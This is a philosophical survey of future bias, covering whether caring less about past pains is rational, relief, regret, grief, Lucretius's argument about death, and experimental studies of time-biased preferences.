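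Caring less about what we can't control also harms our relationships with other people. Epictetus advises a parent kissing a child to remember that the child is mortal, so that the parent won't be disturbed if the child dies. A Stoic father whose child is trapped in a burning house will do everything he can to get in. But if the roof falls and he can do nothing more, he is supposed to be calm, even while the child is still alive inside. Most people would think this father had stopped caring about his child too early.

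A milder view is only that things we cannot change merit *less* concern. *Future bias in action* suggests this when it describes a general disposition to "accept the things we cannot change". Someone who holds this view can still think agony is very bad. But the view implies that the father should be somewhat less distressed once the roof has fallen, and it is hard to see why he should be.

### Only Action Fixes Utility

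Kauppinen also thinks that agency matters to how people should feel about their pains. However, he looks at what they have already chosen, whereas the control argument looks at what they can still prevent. The cases of Jack's dinner, Victoria's lawn and Tom's soup kitchen have more or less convinced him that unrestricted future bias is irrational. He thinks they support only a limited principle, which he calls *Only Action Fixes Utility*. It has two parts:

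- If you act on the basis of giving an outcome a certain utility, you must give it the same utility whenever it is relevant to what you do or feel, unless you learn something new about it.
- If you do not act on that basis, and never have and never will, you may give the outcome different utilities at different times, at least where pleasure and pain are concerned.

An outcome's *utility* here is the value that a person's preferences give it, and she acts on those preferences if they help to explain her choice. Kauppinen calls future bias *pure* when nobody acts on it. He thinks pure future bias is permissible but not required.

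Victoria chose to sunbathe because she valued it more than mowing, so she must still value it more in the evening, and she no longer wishes she had mown. Tom must still count his five hours at the soup kitchen as the sacrifice he thought they were when he signed up, so he can go home when they are over. The principle would also protect Dolores from the doctor with the pills. She took Sunday's pill because the long Monday operation was the worse possibility, so on Tuesday she must still regard it as worse and refuse the second pill. Tim should press the button because he can affect his past shocks.

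Parfit's patient made no choice, so he may still hope that his ten hours of pain are over. Kauppinen changes the case so that the patient does choose. In *Chosen Operations*, you arrive at the hospital on Monday and can have either a four-hour operation on Tuesday or a two-hour one on Thursday, both equally painful. You sensibly choose Thursday. On Wednesday you wake up confused, not knowing whether you have had an operation. Should you wish that you had chosen Tuesday?

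Kauppinen thinks not. He might feel "a twinge of disappointment" and wish it were Friday already, but he would not wish that he had chosen differently. He would tell himself that it was a pity the operation was still to come, but that the less painful one, which he had chosen, was only a day away. If the doctors had assigned the operations instead, he could rationally hope on Wednesday that he had already had the long one.

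This distinction differs from the one between settled and preventable harms. Suppose that on Wednesday it is too late for anyone to cancel Thursday's operation. The operation is then equally settled for a patient who chose it and for a patient whose doctors assigned it. The control argument applies equally to both, but according to Kauppinen, only the patient whose doctors assigned it may wish she had had the four-hour operation instead.

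The twinge of disappointment is a problem for him. If he wishes it were Friday, he wishes that the two hours of pain were past rather than future, which looks like future bias about an outcome he has acted on. He may have no second thoughts about his choice, but he still seems to have the bias. A neutralist would say he should not feel the twinge, while someone who thinks future bias is rational would say the twinge shows what he really prefers.

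In *Mistaken Operations*, you again choose Thursday, but when you wake up on Wednesday you learn that you have already had the operation because of a clerical error. Kauppinen thinks you may be relieved, since your choice made no difference to what happened. In his view, people's intuitions change when they switch from choosing an outcome to merely undergoing it, which suggests that agency explains when future bias is wrong.

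His principle may not permit this relief. On Monday you acted on a preference for two hours on Thursday over four hours on Tuesday, and a clerk's later mistake does not change why you made that choice. If you had the long operation, the principle seems to require you to go on thinking it the worse one and to be sorry you had it. Kauppinen could reply that the requirement applies only to choices that take effect. But then you could not know on Wednesday morning what it was rational to hope for until you knew whether the hospital had followed your instructions.

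### When your mother chooses

Kauppinen discusses an objection someone raised to him. You wake up on Wednesday and learn that your mother chose the Thursday operation for you. On his principle, you are permitted to wish that she had chosen Tuesday. Then you learn that you made the choice yourself, and you are no longer permitted to wish for Tuesday. The operation is the same in both cases, so this seems an odd reason for a person's hopes to change.

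Kauppinen denies that this is odd. People already care whether they earned some money or got it from their mother. If a soldier who knew what to expect complains about hauling missiles around, his sergeant can fairly point out that he didn't have to sign up. Kauppinen thinks it would be stranger to wish that your mother had chosen differently. The principle permits this wish but does not require it. When someone acting in your interests makes the choice you would have made, it is natural to treat that choice as your own and be glad of it.

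These comparisons only partly answer the objection. Earning money gives a person something to be proud of that a gift does not, so the outcomes themselves differ. But an hour of surgery is just as painful whoever booked it. The sergeant has a point about complaining, because the soldier has nobody else to blame, but a soldier can admit this and still wish the march were over. Owning up to a choice seems to mean not blaming others for it and not pretending it was a mistake. A patient could do both and still hope her pain was behind her.

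Kauppinen expects critics to say that the principle is ad hoc, designed to fit everyone's intuitions without any independent reason for it. He replies that the neutralists' own reasons support it. Dougherty wrote that inconsistent preferences are a defect because they lead to problems when people act. A preference that nobody ever acts on can't cause such problems. Kauppinen also accepts Dougherty's appeal to agents who exist over time, but only for the goods at stake in their actions. He sees no grounds for extending it to goods they never choose between.

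Kauppinen also argues that people are subjects of experience as well as agents, and that pleasures and pains fundamentally happen to them. He concludes that experiences unconnected with anyone's choices need not meet the standards of consistency that apply to plans. He adds that people do not seem to be future-biased about shameful acts or acts that merit pride, in which they exercise their agency. Recent experiments found no such difference, so this supports his view less than he supposed. He answers the complaint that pure future bias is still arbitrary by comparing it to preferring chocolate ice cream to peppermint, which is arbitrary but harmless. Podgorski's answer about taste applies here too, because being in the past does not make a pain feel any better.

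The reply to the ad hoc charge also depends on a debatable view of why problems in action matter. If the woman with circular preferences about fruit never met a trader, she would lose nothing, but most philosophers would still call her preferences irrational. They think the trader only exposes a fault that was already there. A neutralist can say the same about the doctor with the pills and conclude that future bias is irrational even in a patient who never has to choose. Kauppinen could answer that the woman's preferences conflict at a single moment, whereas a future-biased person's preferences conflict only when we compare different times. He would then have to explain why a conflict over time becomes a fault only when someone acts on it.

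## Relief, regret and the fear of death

Dread seems to fit a coming harm whether or not anyone can prevent it. Other emotions are fitting under different conditions. Nobody can sensibly be relieved that an exam is over while she is still sitting it, or hope for a result she already knows. Some of these conditions concern time, others what a person knows, and only a few what she can do.

### Relief that something is over

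People say "Thank goodness that's over!" after an exam or a visit to the dentist. In *Thank Goodness That's Over* (1959), Prior used the remark to argue against the idea that a tensed statement is just a tenseless statement plus a date. If an exam ends on 15 June 1954, the dated version would be "Thank goodness the exam ends on 15 June 1954". But a student can say that the exam is over without knowing what day it is, and could have known the exam's date for months without feeling any relief. Prior also denied that the remark means that the exam ends at the same time as the speaker's words, asking, "Why should anyone thank goodness for that?"

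So far this is a point about meaning. Turning it into an argument about time takes several more steps:

1. Relief that the exam is over is fitting.
2. An emotion is fitting only if it responds to a fact that merits it.
3. The fact that merits this relief is that the exam is over.
4. Someone could know every fact about dates and the order of events without yet having this reason for relief, so the exam's being over is a further fact.
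5. So some facts are really about what is past, as the dynamic view of time holds.

D. H. Mellor, who defended the static view, replied by dividing the remark in two. "That's over" is true if the speaker says it after the exam ends, which is only a fact about order. "Thank goodness" expresses relief, which is appropriate after something unpleasant. Murray MacBeath objected that Prior was relieved *about* something. He suggested that relief responds to the belief that the exam is over, and Mellor came to agree. A student who misreads the clock has this belief and feels relieved, although the exam is still going on. When the belief is true, it is true only because she has it after the exam. Similarly, someone may know all day that her train leaves at 5.15 but start running only when she realises that it is now 5.10. She runs because she has a new belief about the time.

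This explains why relief comes when it does, but less clearly why it is fitting. If a friend tells the student that she has another hour to go, she will decide that she had nothing to be relieved about, even though she believed that the exam was over. Mellor can say that relief is fitting when the exam ended before she felt relieved, and that "it's over" is her way of thinking about that fact. Prior would ask again why anyone should thank goodness for that. But he has a similar problem, because saying that the exam has *become* past does not explain why anyone should be glad about it.

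Both sides treat relief as a response to news, but another account starts from the experience itself. When a car alarm outside the window stops, the listener seems to feel relieved because he wanted it to stop and it has, without needing to think that the noise is now in the past. On this account, relief at an ending is the last stage of wanting something to end, so he cannot feel it before the alarm stops, even if he knew all along that it would stop at midnight. Relief at good news, by contrast, can be about any time. People are relieved to hear that last week's biopsy was clear, or that tomorrow's storm will miss the coast.

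If this account is right, ordinary relief is weak evidence for future bias. A patient can be relieved that her surgery is over without thinking that its pain matters less than it did. Parfit's patient is a harder case, because he remembers no pain and is in no pain that could stop when the nurse brings her news. But his anxiety about an operation later today does stop, which might explain his relief even if he learns that he had ten hours of pain yesterday. If a drug removed only his anxiety, he would probably still hope that his operation was over, so his hope seems to be about the pain as well.

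Forgotten pain can still disturb people. Suppose you learned that the anaesthetic had failed during an operation you had years ago, and that you had lain awake, paralysed and in pain, and then forgotten it. You would probably be horrified. If you gave past pain no weight, you would have to explain your horror as a reaction to something else, such as the hospital's carelessness or the gap in your memory.

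### Fear, dread and worry

Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677) defines hope and fear as an unsteady joy and an unsteady sadness about something future *or past* whose outcome we doubt. Once the doubt is gone, hope becomes confidence and fear becomes despair. The father in Dummett's example, who has heard that his son's ship went down, fits this definition. He hopes that his son survived and fears that he drowned, although one or the other has already happened. His hope and fear don't depend on whether he can do anything about it.

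Spinoza's definition of fear requires doubt, so the prisoner who is certain that his captors will torture him no longer fears it. Ordinary English is less strict. Marušić (2018), in *Do Reasons Expire?*, says that when we fear something we see it as dangerous, and torture does not become less dangerous by becoming certain. "Dread" is a clearer word for what the prisoner feels. We can dread a harm that is certain, but only if it is still to come. If the father dreads anything, it is the telephone call that will tell him what happened.

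Practical worry, unlike dread, is out of place when nobody can act. A patient who wonders whether to postpone her surgery, and what she would say to the surgeon, is trying to work out what to do. Once the surgeon has given a final refusal to postpone, she has nothing left to work out, and if she keeps trying, she is mistaken about her options.

### Regret

In *An encompassing account of regret*, Richardson (2025) argues that people can regret things about the future, although many philosophers describe regret as an emotion about the past. Someone may regret that she will never see a man face justice or, after a bereavement, that she will never get another birthday call. On this view, the object of regret must be settled. A shopper who regrets an expensive purchase may be able to return it, but she regrets having bought it, and she cannot change that.

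Regret is awkward for anyone who thinks settled harms merit less concern. It is too early to regret a harm that can still be prevented, and once the harm is settled, it matters less on that view.

Bittner (1992), in *Is It Reasonable to Regret Things One Did?*, thinks regret is unreasonable because it adds a second pain to whatever was bad about the action, and he would not mind giving it up. Spinoza likewise wrote that a person who repents of what he did is twice miserable. A driver who dents a neighbour's car can apologise, pay for the repair and drive more carefully without also feeling awful. People can even feel awful instead of doing these things, which Bittner calls "the self-complacency of feeling terrible and leaving it at that".

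Defenders of regret reply that it does more good than this. Justin White points out that regret, both anticipated and retrospective, often plays an important role in deliberation. For example, a man who has decided to give up smoking may refuse a cigarette because he expects to regret smoking it. Daniel Jacobson defines regret partly by its use. He thinks its function is to get people to change their policies, so it is fitting only when it is about their own mistakes.

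An example from Bernard Williams counts against Jacobson. A lorry driver who is driving safely hits and injures a child. He made no mistake and has no policy to change, yet most people would expect him to feel regret and would think it fitting. Richardson adds that even people who have made a mistake often have no policy they could change, which makes it doubtful that changing policies defines regret.

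Much of this dispute is about whether regret does any good, which does not settle whether what someone did merits it. Bittner could judge the child's injury regrettable and still see no point in feeling regret. But caring about something seems to involve being liable to feel bad when it goes badly. If the driver calmly agreed that the injury was regrettable and felt nothing, we would doubt that he cared about the child. Bittner's argument is more convincing about how long regret should last. A driver who still cannot sleep twenty years later would be better off feeling less regret, and so would his family.

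### Why grief fades

Marušić's mother died suddenly in 2007, at the age of 55. He grieved intensely and expected to go on grieving, but within a few weeks he was living much as he had before, and a decade later he felt hardly any grief. He does not think that this was wrong, but he finds it hard to say why. His puzzle comes from four claims that all seem true:

1. Grief is a response to reasons.
2. His reason for grief was his mother's death.
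3. Her death is no less of a loss as time passes.
4. It is not wrong for him to grieve less as time passes.

If the reason stays the same, a person who responds to it properly should apparently go on grieving. The usual explanation for why people stop is that they have to get on with their lives. Marušić had children to look after and a job to do, so it was good for him to stop grieving. But that is the wrong kind of reason, because his grief was about his mother, not himself.

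Martha Nussbaum, writing about her own mother's death, gives better explanations of why grief fades. Over time, a mourner stops expecting to see the dead person at Thanksgiving or to call her at the end of the day, and the dead person becomes less central to the mourner's life. Marušić agrees that these changes make some sense of fading grief, but does not think they are enough. He was grieving because his mother was dead, not because her death had surprised him, and he went on loving her long after his grief had gone. He also wonders why her smaller place in his life was not a further loss to grieve over, for example when she missed the birth of her grandchildren.

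A hardline answer is that reasons for grief never expire, so people who recover are failing to respond to their loss. Marušić rejects this, drawing on aliens imagined by Dan Moller. The Sub-resilient feel the loss of a husband or wife as deeply after fifty years as after half an hour, and they do not seem more rational than we are. Moller's Super-resilient would risk great harm for their spouses, but if a spouse dies suddenly in front of them, they shrug and see what is on television. They do not seem to be responding properly either.

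Marušić objects to comparing distance in time to distance between people. On that comparison, he has more reason to grieve for his own mother than for a stranger's, so he may also have more reason to grieve for a recent death than for an old one. But he thinks "she was not my mother" makes sense of not grieving in a way that "she died long ago" does not. He ultimately thinks the puzzle has no solution. *On the Appropriateness of Grief to Its Object* describes his conclusion as the view that fading grief is rationally incomprehensible, which is not the same as irrational. In a later book, discussed in New Books Network's *On the Temporality of Emotions*, he treats this "puzzle of accommodation" as a general feature of our mental lives.

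Neither contrast explains why grief fades. His mother's death was already past and settled on the first day, when his grief was strongest. If being unable to change a loss were a reason to grieve less, he would have had that reason from the start.

A more promising answer is that grief responds to many losses rather than a single fact. When someone dies, the people close to her lose many things they would have done together, and it can take them years to discover what these were. Grief might then fade because they come to understand the loss, rather than because their reason for it has expired. A loss also may not merit the same grief at every later moment. Schönherr observes in *Two problems of fitting grief* that philosophers' conclusions about the rationality of grief all depend on a perceived gap between how little grief people feel and how much they ought to feel. A death might merit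 a period of grief, as a good joke merits a laugh but not years of laughing. Marušić could still ask what makes the right period end when it does.

Spinoza argued in the *Ethics* (Part IV, Proposition 62) that, so far as the mind follows reason, past, present and future things affect it equally. Through reason we understand things as necessary, whereas in imagination we respond more strongly to what seems close. But he thought it did matter to people's feelings whether a loss could have been prevented, remarking in Part V that sadness over a lost good lessens when the person who lost it realises he could not have kept it. Since he believed that everything happens necessarily, the same consolation should be available for every harm, including those still to come.

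He seems to be right about how people feel. Parents whose child died of an untreatable illness may well suffer less than parents who think an earlier visit to the doctor would have saved theirs. But the first parents are probably spared only guilt and regret, and they have just as much reason to grieve.

### Lucretius and the time before birth

Lucretius, a Roman poet of the first century BC, thought that people could cure themselves of the fear of death by looking back. When Carthage and Rome were fighting over who would rule the world, he reminds his readers, we felt no distress, because we did not exist yet. We will not exist after death either, so nothing that happens then can distress us. In a second passage he compares the time before birth to a mirror in which nature shows us the time after death. Cyr, in *Prenatal and Posthumous Nonexistence*, sets out the argument as follows:

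1. Not existing before birth is not bad for the person who is later born.
2. Not existing after death does not differ from this in any way that affects how bad it is.
3. So death is not bad for the person who dies.

"Death" here means being dead, since dying can hurt. The argument also assumes there is no afterlife. Warren (2001), in *Lucretius, Symmetry Arguments, and Fearing Death*, points out that the comparison has two readings.

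| | The time before birth | The time after death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How things are for us at that time | It was nothing to us then. | It will be nothing to us then. |
| How we feel about it during our lives | When we look back, it is nothing to us. | When we look forward, it should be nothing to us. |

Warren concludes from the tenses of the Latin verbs that Lucretius meant the comparison in the first row. If so, Lucretius showed only that being dead will not hurt. A person can accept this and still mind, while alive, that their life will end. Epicurus, whose philosophy Lucretius was presenting, addressed this worry with a further principle, that it is irrational to fear in advance something we know will be painless when it comes.

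That principle is doubtful. Suppose she learns that a stroke tomorrow will leave her contented but unable to recognise her children. She has good reason to be appalled, even though she will feel no distress afterwards.

Most philosophers who think that death is bad for the person who dies say that it deprives her of good things she would otherwise have had. This explains how a painless state can be bad, but it also makes the comparison in the second row harder to reject. A woman who lives happily from 1940 to 2020 would have had ten more good years if she had lived until 2030, or if she had been born in 1930 and still died in 2020. If missing the later ten years is bad for her, it is hard to see why missing the earlier ten is not.

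Fred Feldman suggests that we could start to see late birth as bad too. Cyr finds this harder to believe than Lucretius's conclusion. Feldman's suggestion may seem odd partly because people who imagine being born earlier tend to move their death back as well, and a life from 1930 to 2010 is no longer than one from 1940 to 2020. If the date of death stays fixed, an earlier birth means a longer life, and it is less strange to think that someone born late has missed something.

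### Could you have been born earlier?

Thomas Nagel replied that death, unlike the time before birth, deprives us of life we could have had. If a man had not died when he did, he would have gone on living, but "anyone born substantially earlier than he was would have been someone else". If so, a person born in 1940 was not deprived of the 1930s.

Fischer gives an example that makes this doubtful. A clinic freezes a fertilised egg for some years, then thaws it, and it develops into a child. The clinic could have thawed the egg much earlier, so this child apparently could have been born earlier. If Nagel's reply explained why people do not mind being born late, the child should mind her years in the freezer as other people mind dying young, but it seems unlikely that she would.

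Frederik Kaufman defends a modified version of Nagel's reply. He distinguishes a person in the "thin" sense, whatever makes someone that individual, such as a body or a soul, from a person in the "thick" sense, which includes her memories, values and character. The child from the frozen egg could have been born decades earlier in the thin sense, but she would have grown up with different friends and ideas and become a different thick person. Kaufman thinks that when people mind dying, they mind what their thick selves will lose.

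But people often wish for lives that would have made them different thick persons. For example, some wish they had been born to richer parents, and this does not seem confused. Kaufman would have to explain why it makes sense to wish for richer parents but not for an earlier birth. Nagel was not fully convinced by his own reply. He wrote in a footnote that he suspected the answer lay in people's different attitudes to their past and future, and he mentioned Parfit's work.

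### The appeal to future bias

Anthony Brueckner and John Martin Fischer developed that suggestion. They imagine that you are in hospital to test a drug that gives you an hour of intense pleasure and then makes you forget it. You wake up, and the nurse says you either took the drug yesterday or will take it tomorrow. You hope it will be tomorrow. In the same way, they argue, we care about the future goods that death takes from us but not about the past goods we missed by being born late.

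The argument that late birth is not bad at all requires past pleasures to count for nothing, and the example does not show that they do. Both hours are equally pleasant, so someone who used future bias only to break ties would have the same hope. If past pleasures counted for a fifth as much as future ones, as they do for Dougherty's Victoria, missing ten good years before birth would be as bad as dying two years early.

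A follower of Lucretius could also agree that people have this preference and call it irrational. Brueckner and Fischer later accepted that their argument should be about which attitudes are rational, and Fischer has defended the bias partly by pointing to its evolutionary advantages. In their revised version, death is bad for a person because, at certain times in her life, it is rational for her to care about the pleasures she would have had if she had lived longer. It is not rational for her to care in this way about the pleasures she would have had if she had been born earlier.

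Keats was born in 1795 and died at 25, and both his birth and his death are long past for us. Yet we think it was bad for him to die so young, and not that it was bad for him to be born so late. The revised version can explain this because it refers to times during a person's life, and while Keats was alive, the years after his death were still in the future.

In *Is Temporal Bias Key to Justifying Fischer's Asymmetry?*, Timmerman points out that an event's being bad for someone seems to explain why she should care about it, not the other way round. He therefore reads the "because" as a claim about evidence, meaning that if it is not rational to care about missing something, this is a sign that missing it is not bad. But then Lucretius's opponents can use future bias as evidence only if they already know it is rational, and the arguments about Dolores and Tim have left that unsettled.

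Timmerman also doubts that the bias tracks what is good for people. If his partner Amanda were in Parfit's hospital, he would hope, for her sake, that she was the patient with the shorter operation still to come. If she were testing the drug, he would not mind which day she took it. This shows that his concern for her is neutral between past and future, but other people's may not be. It is risky to rely on his reaction, because the recent experiments found future bias about distant strangers too.

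### Settled births and postponable deaths

Late birth and early death also differ in that only early death can still be prevented. A woman born in 1940 cannot change her year of birth to 1930, but she may be able to live longer by giving up smoking. Fischer mentions this as a further reason to care especially about the future, since causes come before their effects. Timmerman uses it to defend a different view. He thinks missing the years before birth can be just as bad for someone as missing the years after death, and it can even be fitting to feel bad about it. But he thinks people should direct their practical thinking mostly towards death, because they can affect when it comes.

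This is a good explanation of why people plan around their deaths and not their births, but not of why they mind the two so differently. Suppose a woman of thirty learns that she has an incurable illness and will die next spring whatever anyone does. Her death is now as settled as her birth. If only the chance of postponing death made the difference, she would have no more reason to mind losing the next fifty years than to mind having missed the fifty before she was born, and almost nobody would think that.

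In the opposite case, an earlier birth can still be brought about or prevented, which requires the demon's time machine. A woman who grew from a frozen egg learns that if she gives up next week's holiday, the clinic will turn out to have thawed her ten years earlier. She will then have had ten more happy years, which she has forgotten. If people didn't mind being born late only because they can't control it, she should be eager to accept. Many people would probably keep the holiday, which suggests that they care less about the extra years because those years would be in the past.

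It is settled that everyone will die, but for most people, when they die depends partly on what they do. Warren separates the fear that one's life will end at all from the fear that it will end too soon, and worrying about one's blood pressure makes sense only as a response to the second. A person may also regret that human beings are mortal, an example Richardson takes from Michael Cholbi. Nobody can change this, and a good result from the doctor does not make the regret any less fitting.

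## Evolutionary explanations and the experiments that test them

Several philosophers have suggested that natural selection made people care more about coming pains than past ones. Parfit and Paul Horwich sketched the idea in the 1980s, and James Maclaurin and Heather Dyke developed it in a 2002 paper on Prior's remark "Thank goodness that's over". Suhler and Callender (2012), in *Thank Goodness That Argument Is Over*, added evidence from experimental psychology. The account goes roughly as follows:

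1. Our ancestors could picture events that had happened and events that might happen, and both could stir their feelings.
2. Feelings change behaviour. Someone who is afraid of going thirsty tomorrow is more likely to stay near water today.
3. Our ancestors could avoid many future harms or make them less bad, so strong feelings about these harms helped them survive and have children.
4. They could not undo past harms. Equally strong feelings about those would have taken up their attention and mostly changed nothing.
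5. So those who felt more strongly about the future than the past left more descendants, who inherited the tendency.
6. People judge how bad an event is partly by how strongly they feel when they think about it, so they come to prefer their pains to be past and their pleasures to be future.

The fourth step includes the word "mostly" because bad feelings about the past can be useful. A child who still shudders at the memory of a burn will keep away from the stove. People also generally do better if they prefer their whole lives to contain less pain. Evolution therefore gives us reason to expect people to care less about past pain than future pain, but not to ignore it.

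According to the *practical irrelevance hypothesis*, people care less about the past because nobody can affect it. In *Future bias in action*, Andrew Latham, Kristie Miller, James Norton and Christian Tarsney distinguish two versions of this hypothesis that earlier writers had seldom separated. According to *narrow adaptation*, people inherited a fairly inflexible disposition to care less about the past, whatever they believe about affecting it. They compare this to people's distaste for grass, which presumably evolved because grass does not nourish us. Grass tastes bad whether or not people believe this. According to *cognitive mediation*, people care less about any event they believe they cannot affect, and past events are the most common example. Changing that belief should therefore change how much they care.

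| | Narrow adaptation | Cognitive mediation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A past pain that someone can still affect | She cares as little about it as about other past pains. | She cares about it more. |
| A future pain that she cannot prevent | She dreads it as much as any other future pain. | She cares about it less. |
| Her opinion of her own preference | She may have the preference without thinking it correct. | She thinks it correct to about the extent that she has it. |

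Maclaurin and Dyke seem to have narrow adaptation in mind. Suhler and Callender are harder to classify. They deny that evolution produced a new mechanism just for valuing the past and the future, but their explanation also doesn't mention beliefs about control.

### Shocks that a choice can affect

Latham and his colleagues tested the two versions with a story based on Tarsney's case of the time-travelling torturer. Aliens called the Predictors abduct you and give you so many painful electric shocks that you lose count. Before letting you go, they offer you one final shock. If you accept, you will already have had 10,000 shocks. If you refuse, you will already have had 10,100, because one of the aliens will travel back a week and report your choice. In another version of the story, refusing means 10,001 earlier shocks, so the total is the same whatever you choose.

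Other participants read a story in which they had no choice. The aliens had assigned them at random to one of two schedules, with the same numbers of shocks, and the participants said which schedule they hoped to be on. The researchers also asked some people what they would choose or hope for, and others which choice or schedule was better, which made eight conditions. They recruited 1,462 Americans online and analysed the answers of 743. Most of those excluded had failed a question about the numbers in the story.

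The table gives the percentage of people who favoured having the extra shocks in the past over having one more in the future.

| | 1 extra past shock | 100 extra past shocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they would hope for, with no choice | 76.2 | 69.0 |
| What they would choose | 60.2 | 60.0 |
| Which schedule is better, with no choice | 83.7 | 66.3 |
| Which choice is better | 64.9 | 40.2 |

Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers meant more future bias and 4 was neutral. The average was 5.07 among people who had no choice and 4.25 among people whose choice affected the past. Narrow adaptation predicts no difference between these groups, so the result supports cognitive mediation.

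But much of the bias remained. When one more shock would have prevented 100 earlier ones, 60 per cent still said they would refuse it, and about 37 per cent said they would accept. More people were willing to accept than Dorsey expected, but the result also counts against Kauppinen's claim that people are neutral about time when they make real choices about pain. If people cared less about past shocks only because they could not affect them, nearly everyone should have accepted.

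The researchers suggest that some participants, after a lifetime of being unable to affect the past, could not fully imagine doing so. The story may have made this harder because the aliens predicted the choice before the experiment began. Some participants may therefore have thought of the earlier shocks as settled and refused the last one for the same reason a causal decision theorist takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Narrow adaptation may also explain any bias that control does not.

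Another difficulty is that only the participants who could affect the past were making a choice. Kauppinen's principle, that people must value an outcome consistently once they act on it, would lead us to expect less bias among them simply because they were choosing. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell participants that someone else's decision will determine how many shocks they have already had. Cognitive mediation might still predict less concern for those shocks than for shocks the participants could affect themselves, but Kauppinen's principle would no longer apply.

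Comparing what people said they would do with what they thought was better also gave a mixed result. When there were as many past shocks as future ones, the two questions got similar answers, as cognitive mediation predicts. When there were more past shocks, people were more likely to say they would favour the past shocks than to say that doing so was better. The researchers think some participants could see the case for having fewer shocks overall but still felt more strongly about the one to come.

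### Future pains that nobody can prevent

Latham and his colleagues let people affect the past, but they did not compare a future shock that people could prevent with one that they could not. Their results therefore do not show that people care less about settled future harms, such as the torture of Parfit's prisoner. The people assigned to schedules provide a little evidence about the role of control. They were captives with no apparent way of avoiding the final shock, so both the past and the future shocks were settled for them. More than two-thirds still hoped for the past shocks, and a belief about control cannot easily explain this preference.

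A direct test would be to describe the same future pain to two groups and tell only one of them that it was unavoidable. The researchers proposed a "time-reversed" study of this kind. If cognitive mediation is correct, they expect future bias to be weaker when people cannot affect the future.

Some experiments by Latham, Miller and Norton with Preston Greene suggest the opposite. Participants imagine being an astronaut halfway through a ten-year voyage. The ship serves bland food every day except one, when it serves the astronaut's most disliked meal. The astronaut wakes from a dream about this meal and cannot remember for a moment whether it has come yet. In the first study, people rated how much they agreed with a statement that they would prefer to learn that the meal came yesterday, or that it would come tomorrow. Most preferred yesterday. *Why are people so darn past biased?* instead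 used a scale from "yesterday" to "tomorrow", and most people wanted the meal to come tomorrow.

The researchers explained this with the *mitigation hypothesis*. The new scale looks like a timeline, so people may have felt they were choosing where to put the meal on it. A meal tomorrow, unlike one that is over, might still turn out less bad than expected. On this hypothesis, people prefer pain to be in the past only when they see the future pain as fixed.

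*Capacity for Simulation and Mitigation Drives Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Time-Biases* (2021) distinguishes two ways this could work. People might think of a particular remedy, such as saving some of today's bland food to eat tomorrow, or they might assume that future events in general can still improve. To find out which, the researchers asked some participants about an astronaut who was out of contact with Earth and could do nothing about the release of embarrassing photographs. On average, people still wanted the release to be in the future, which suggests that they were relying on the general assumption rather than a particular remedy.

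Cognitive mediation and the mitigation hypothesis make different predictions about the proposed time-reversed study. If people learn that a future pain is unavoidable, cognitive mediation predicts that they will care about it less and so have less reason to want it in the past. The mitigation hypothesis predicts that they will have more reason to want it in the past, because they will stop hoping it turns out better. But people who expect a preventable harm to turn out smaller than a fixed one may care just as much about each unit of pain, so a fair test would have to keep the expected amount of pain the same in both cases.

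The evidence for mitigation is also weaker than it looks. The researchers inferred it from a change in the answer scale, and they never told participants whether the future meal was fixed or open. If we convert their averages to a scale on which 7 means a strong preference for the future, people scored 4.69 for bad events and 4.85 for good ones. They leaned towards the future almost equally in both cases, so perhaps they were just drawn to "tomorrow". *Belief in Robust Temporal Passage (Probably) Does Not Explain Future-Bias* reports another astronaut experiment, in which participants chose between statements worded almost exactly like the ends of the new scale. About 71 per cent wanted the disliked meal to have come yesterday.

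### Fair pay and ten disliked meals

Before anyone had tested Parfit's hospital case, Eugene Caruso, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published several studies of how people value past and future events (2008). Participants who imagined doing boring data entry in the future thought they should be paid about 60 per cent more than participants who imagined having already done it. *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?* reports that people also awarded 42 per cent more to the victim of a drunk driver when they imagined her suffering as still to come. They chose a bottle of wine that was 37 per cent more expensive to thank a friend for a future stay in a holiday home than for a past one.

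A later theory of this difference supports the sixth step of the evolutionary account. According to the theory, future events seem more controllable and less certain than past ones, and they seem to be getting closer. All three tend to strengthen people's feelings about an event, and control and closeness also draw attention to it. People then value an event more because they notice it and feel strongly about it.

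But when the same participants judged both past and future work, they set the same pay for each, which suggests that they did not think the difference was justified once they noticed it. Parfit's patient compares a past pain directly with a future one and still prefers the past one, so valuing future events more may not be the same as future bias. Valuing future events more also seemed limited to participants' own events, since they set the same pay for a stranger's past and future data entry. Greene's group, however, found future bias about other people's meals as well as participants' own.

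Greene, Latham and colleagues (2021), in *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse*, made the choice less equal. The astronaut has either eaten the disliked meal ten times, most recently yesterday, or will eat it once, tomorrow. Some participants imagined being the astronaut, and others considered an astronaut called Freddie. Other versions used a favourite meal. They analysed answers from 302 people.

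| | Prefer ten in the past | Prefer one in the future | No preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disliked meal, for themselves | 62.5% | 18.2% | 19.3% |
| Disliked meal, for Freddie | 77.1% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Favourite meal, for themselves | 65.7% | 12.9% | 21.4% |
| Favourite meal, for Freddie | 64.9% | 16.2% | 18.9% |

Most people therefore preferred ten bad meals in the past to one in the future, as Parfit would have expected. But they also preferred ten good meals in the past to one in the future, so they must have given past pleasures some weight. The researchers had wrongly expected people to want fewer bad meals for Freddie.

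Greene's group proposed that people treated Freddie differently from the stranger doing data entry because they could imagine being Freddie and answer as they would for themselves. Freddie has a name, a job and a favourite meal, which makes him easier to imagine. Caruso, Latham and Miller later tested this idea by having some participants first imagine the events in detail. They found no evidence for it, and their results suggest that the difference in how people value past and future events is less reliable than the 2008 studies made it seem.

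In *How Much Do We Discount Past Pleasures?*, Greene, Latham and colleagues looked for the point at which past pleasures become large enough to outweigh future ones. People still preferred a future pleasure to a past one twice as great. The typical person, then, seems to switch to preferring the past pleasure when it is somewhere between two and ten times as great. Dougherty's Victoria, who switches at five times, may be fairly ordinary in this respect. For disliked meals, most people would have to count a past meal as less than a tenth as bad as a future one.

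### Remembering the pain

Lee, Hoerl and colleagues (2020) found a much weaker bias about pain. In *Pain in the Past and Pleasure in the Future*, they asked adults and children which of two people they would rather be, such as one who had a painful injection in the last three months or one who will have one in the next three. When each person had a single injection or dental procedure, 36 of 37 adults preferred the past one. The researchers then raised the number of past events to two, four and so on, up to ten. Most people preferred the single future event once there were two past ones. To check that people were not just reacting to the change between questions, the researchers started another 100 adults at two against one, and two was again the most common number at which people first preferred the future event. A minority said they would not switch until there were more than ten past events,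 or would never switch.

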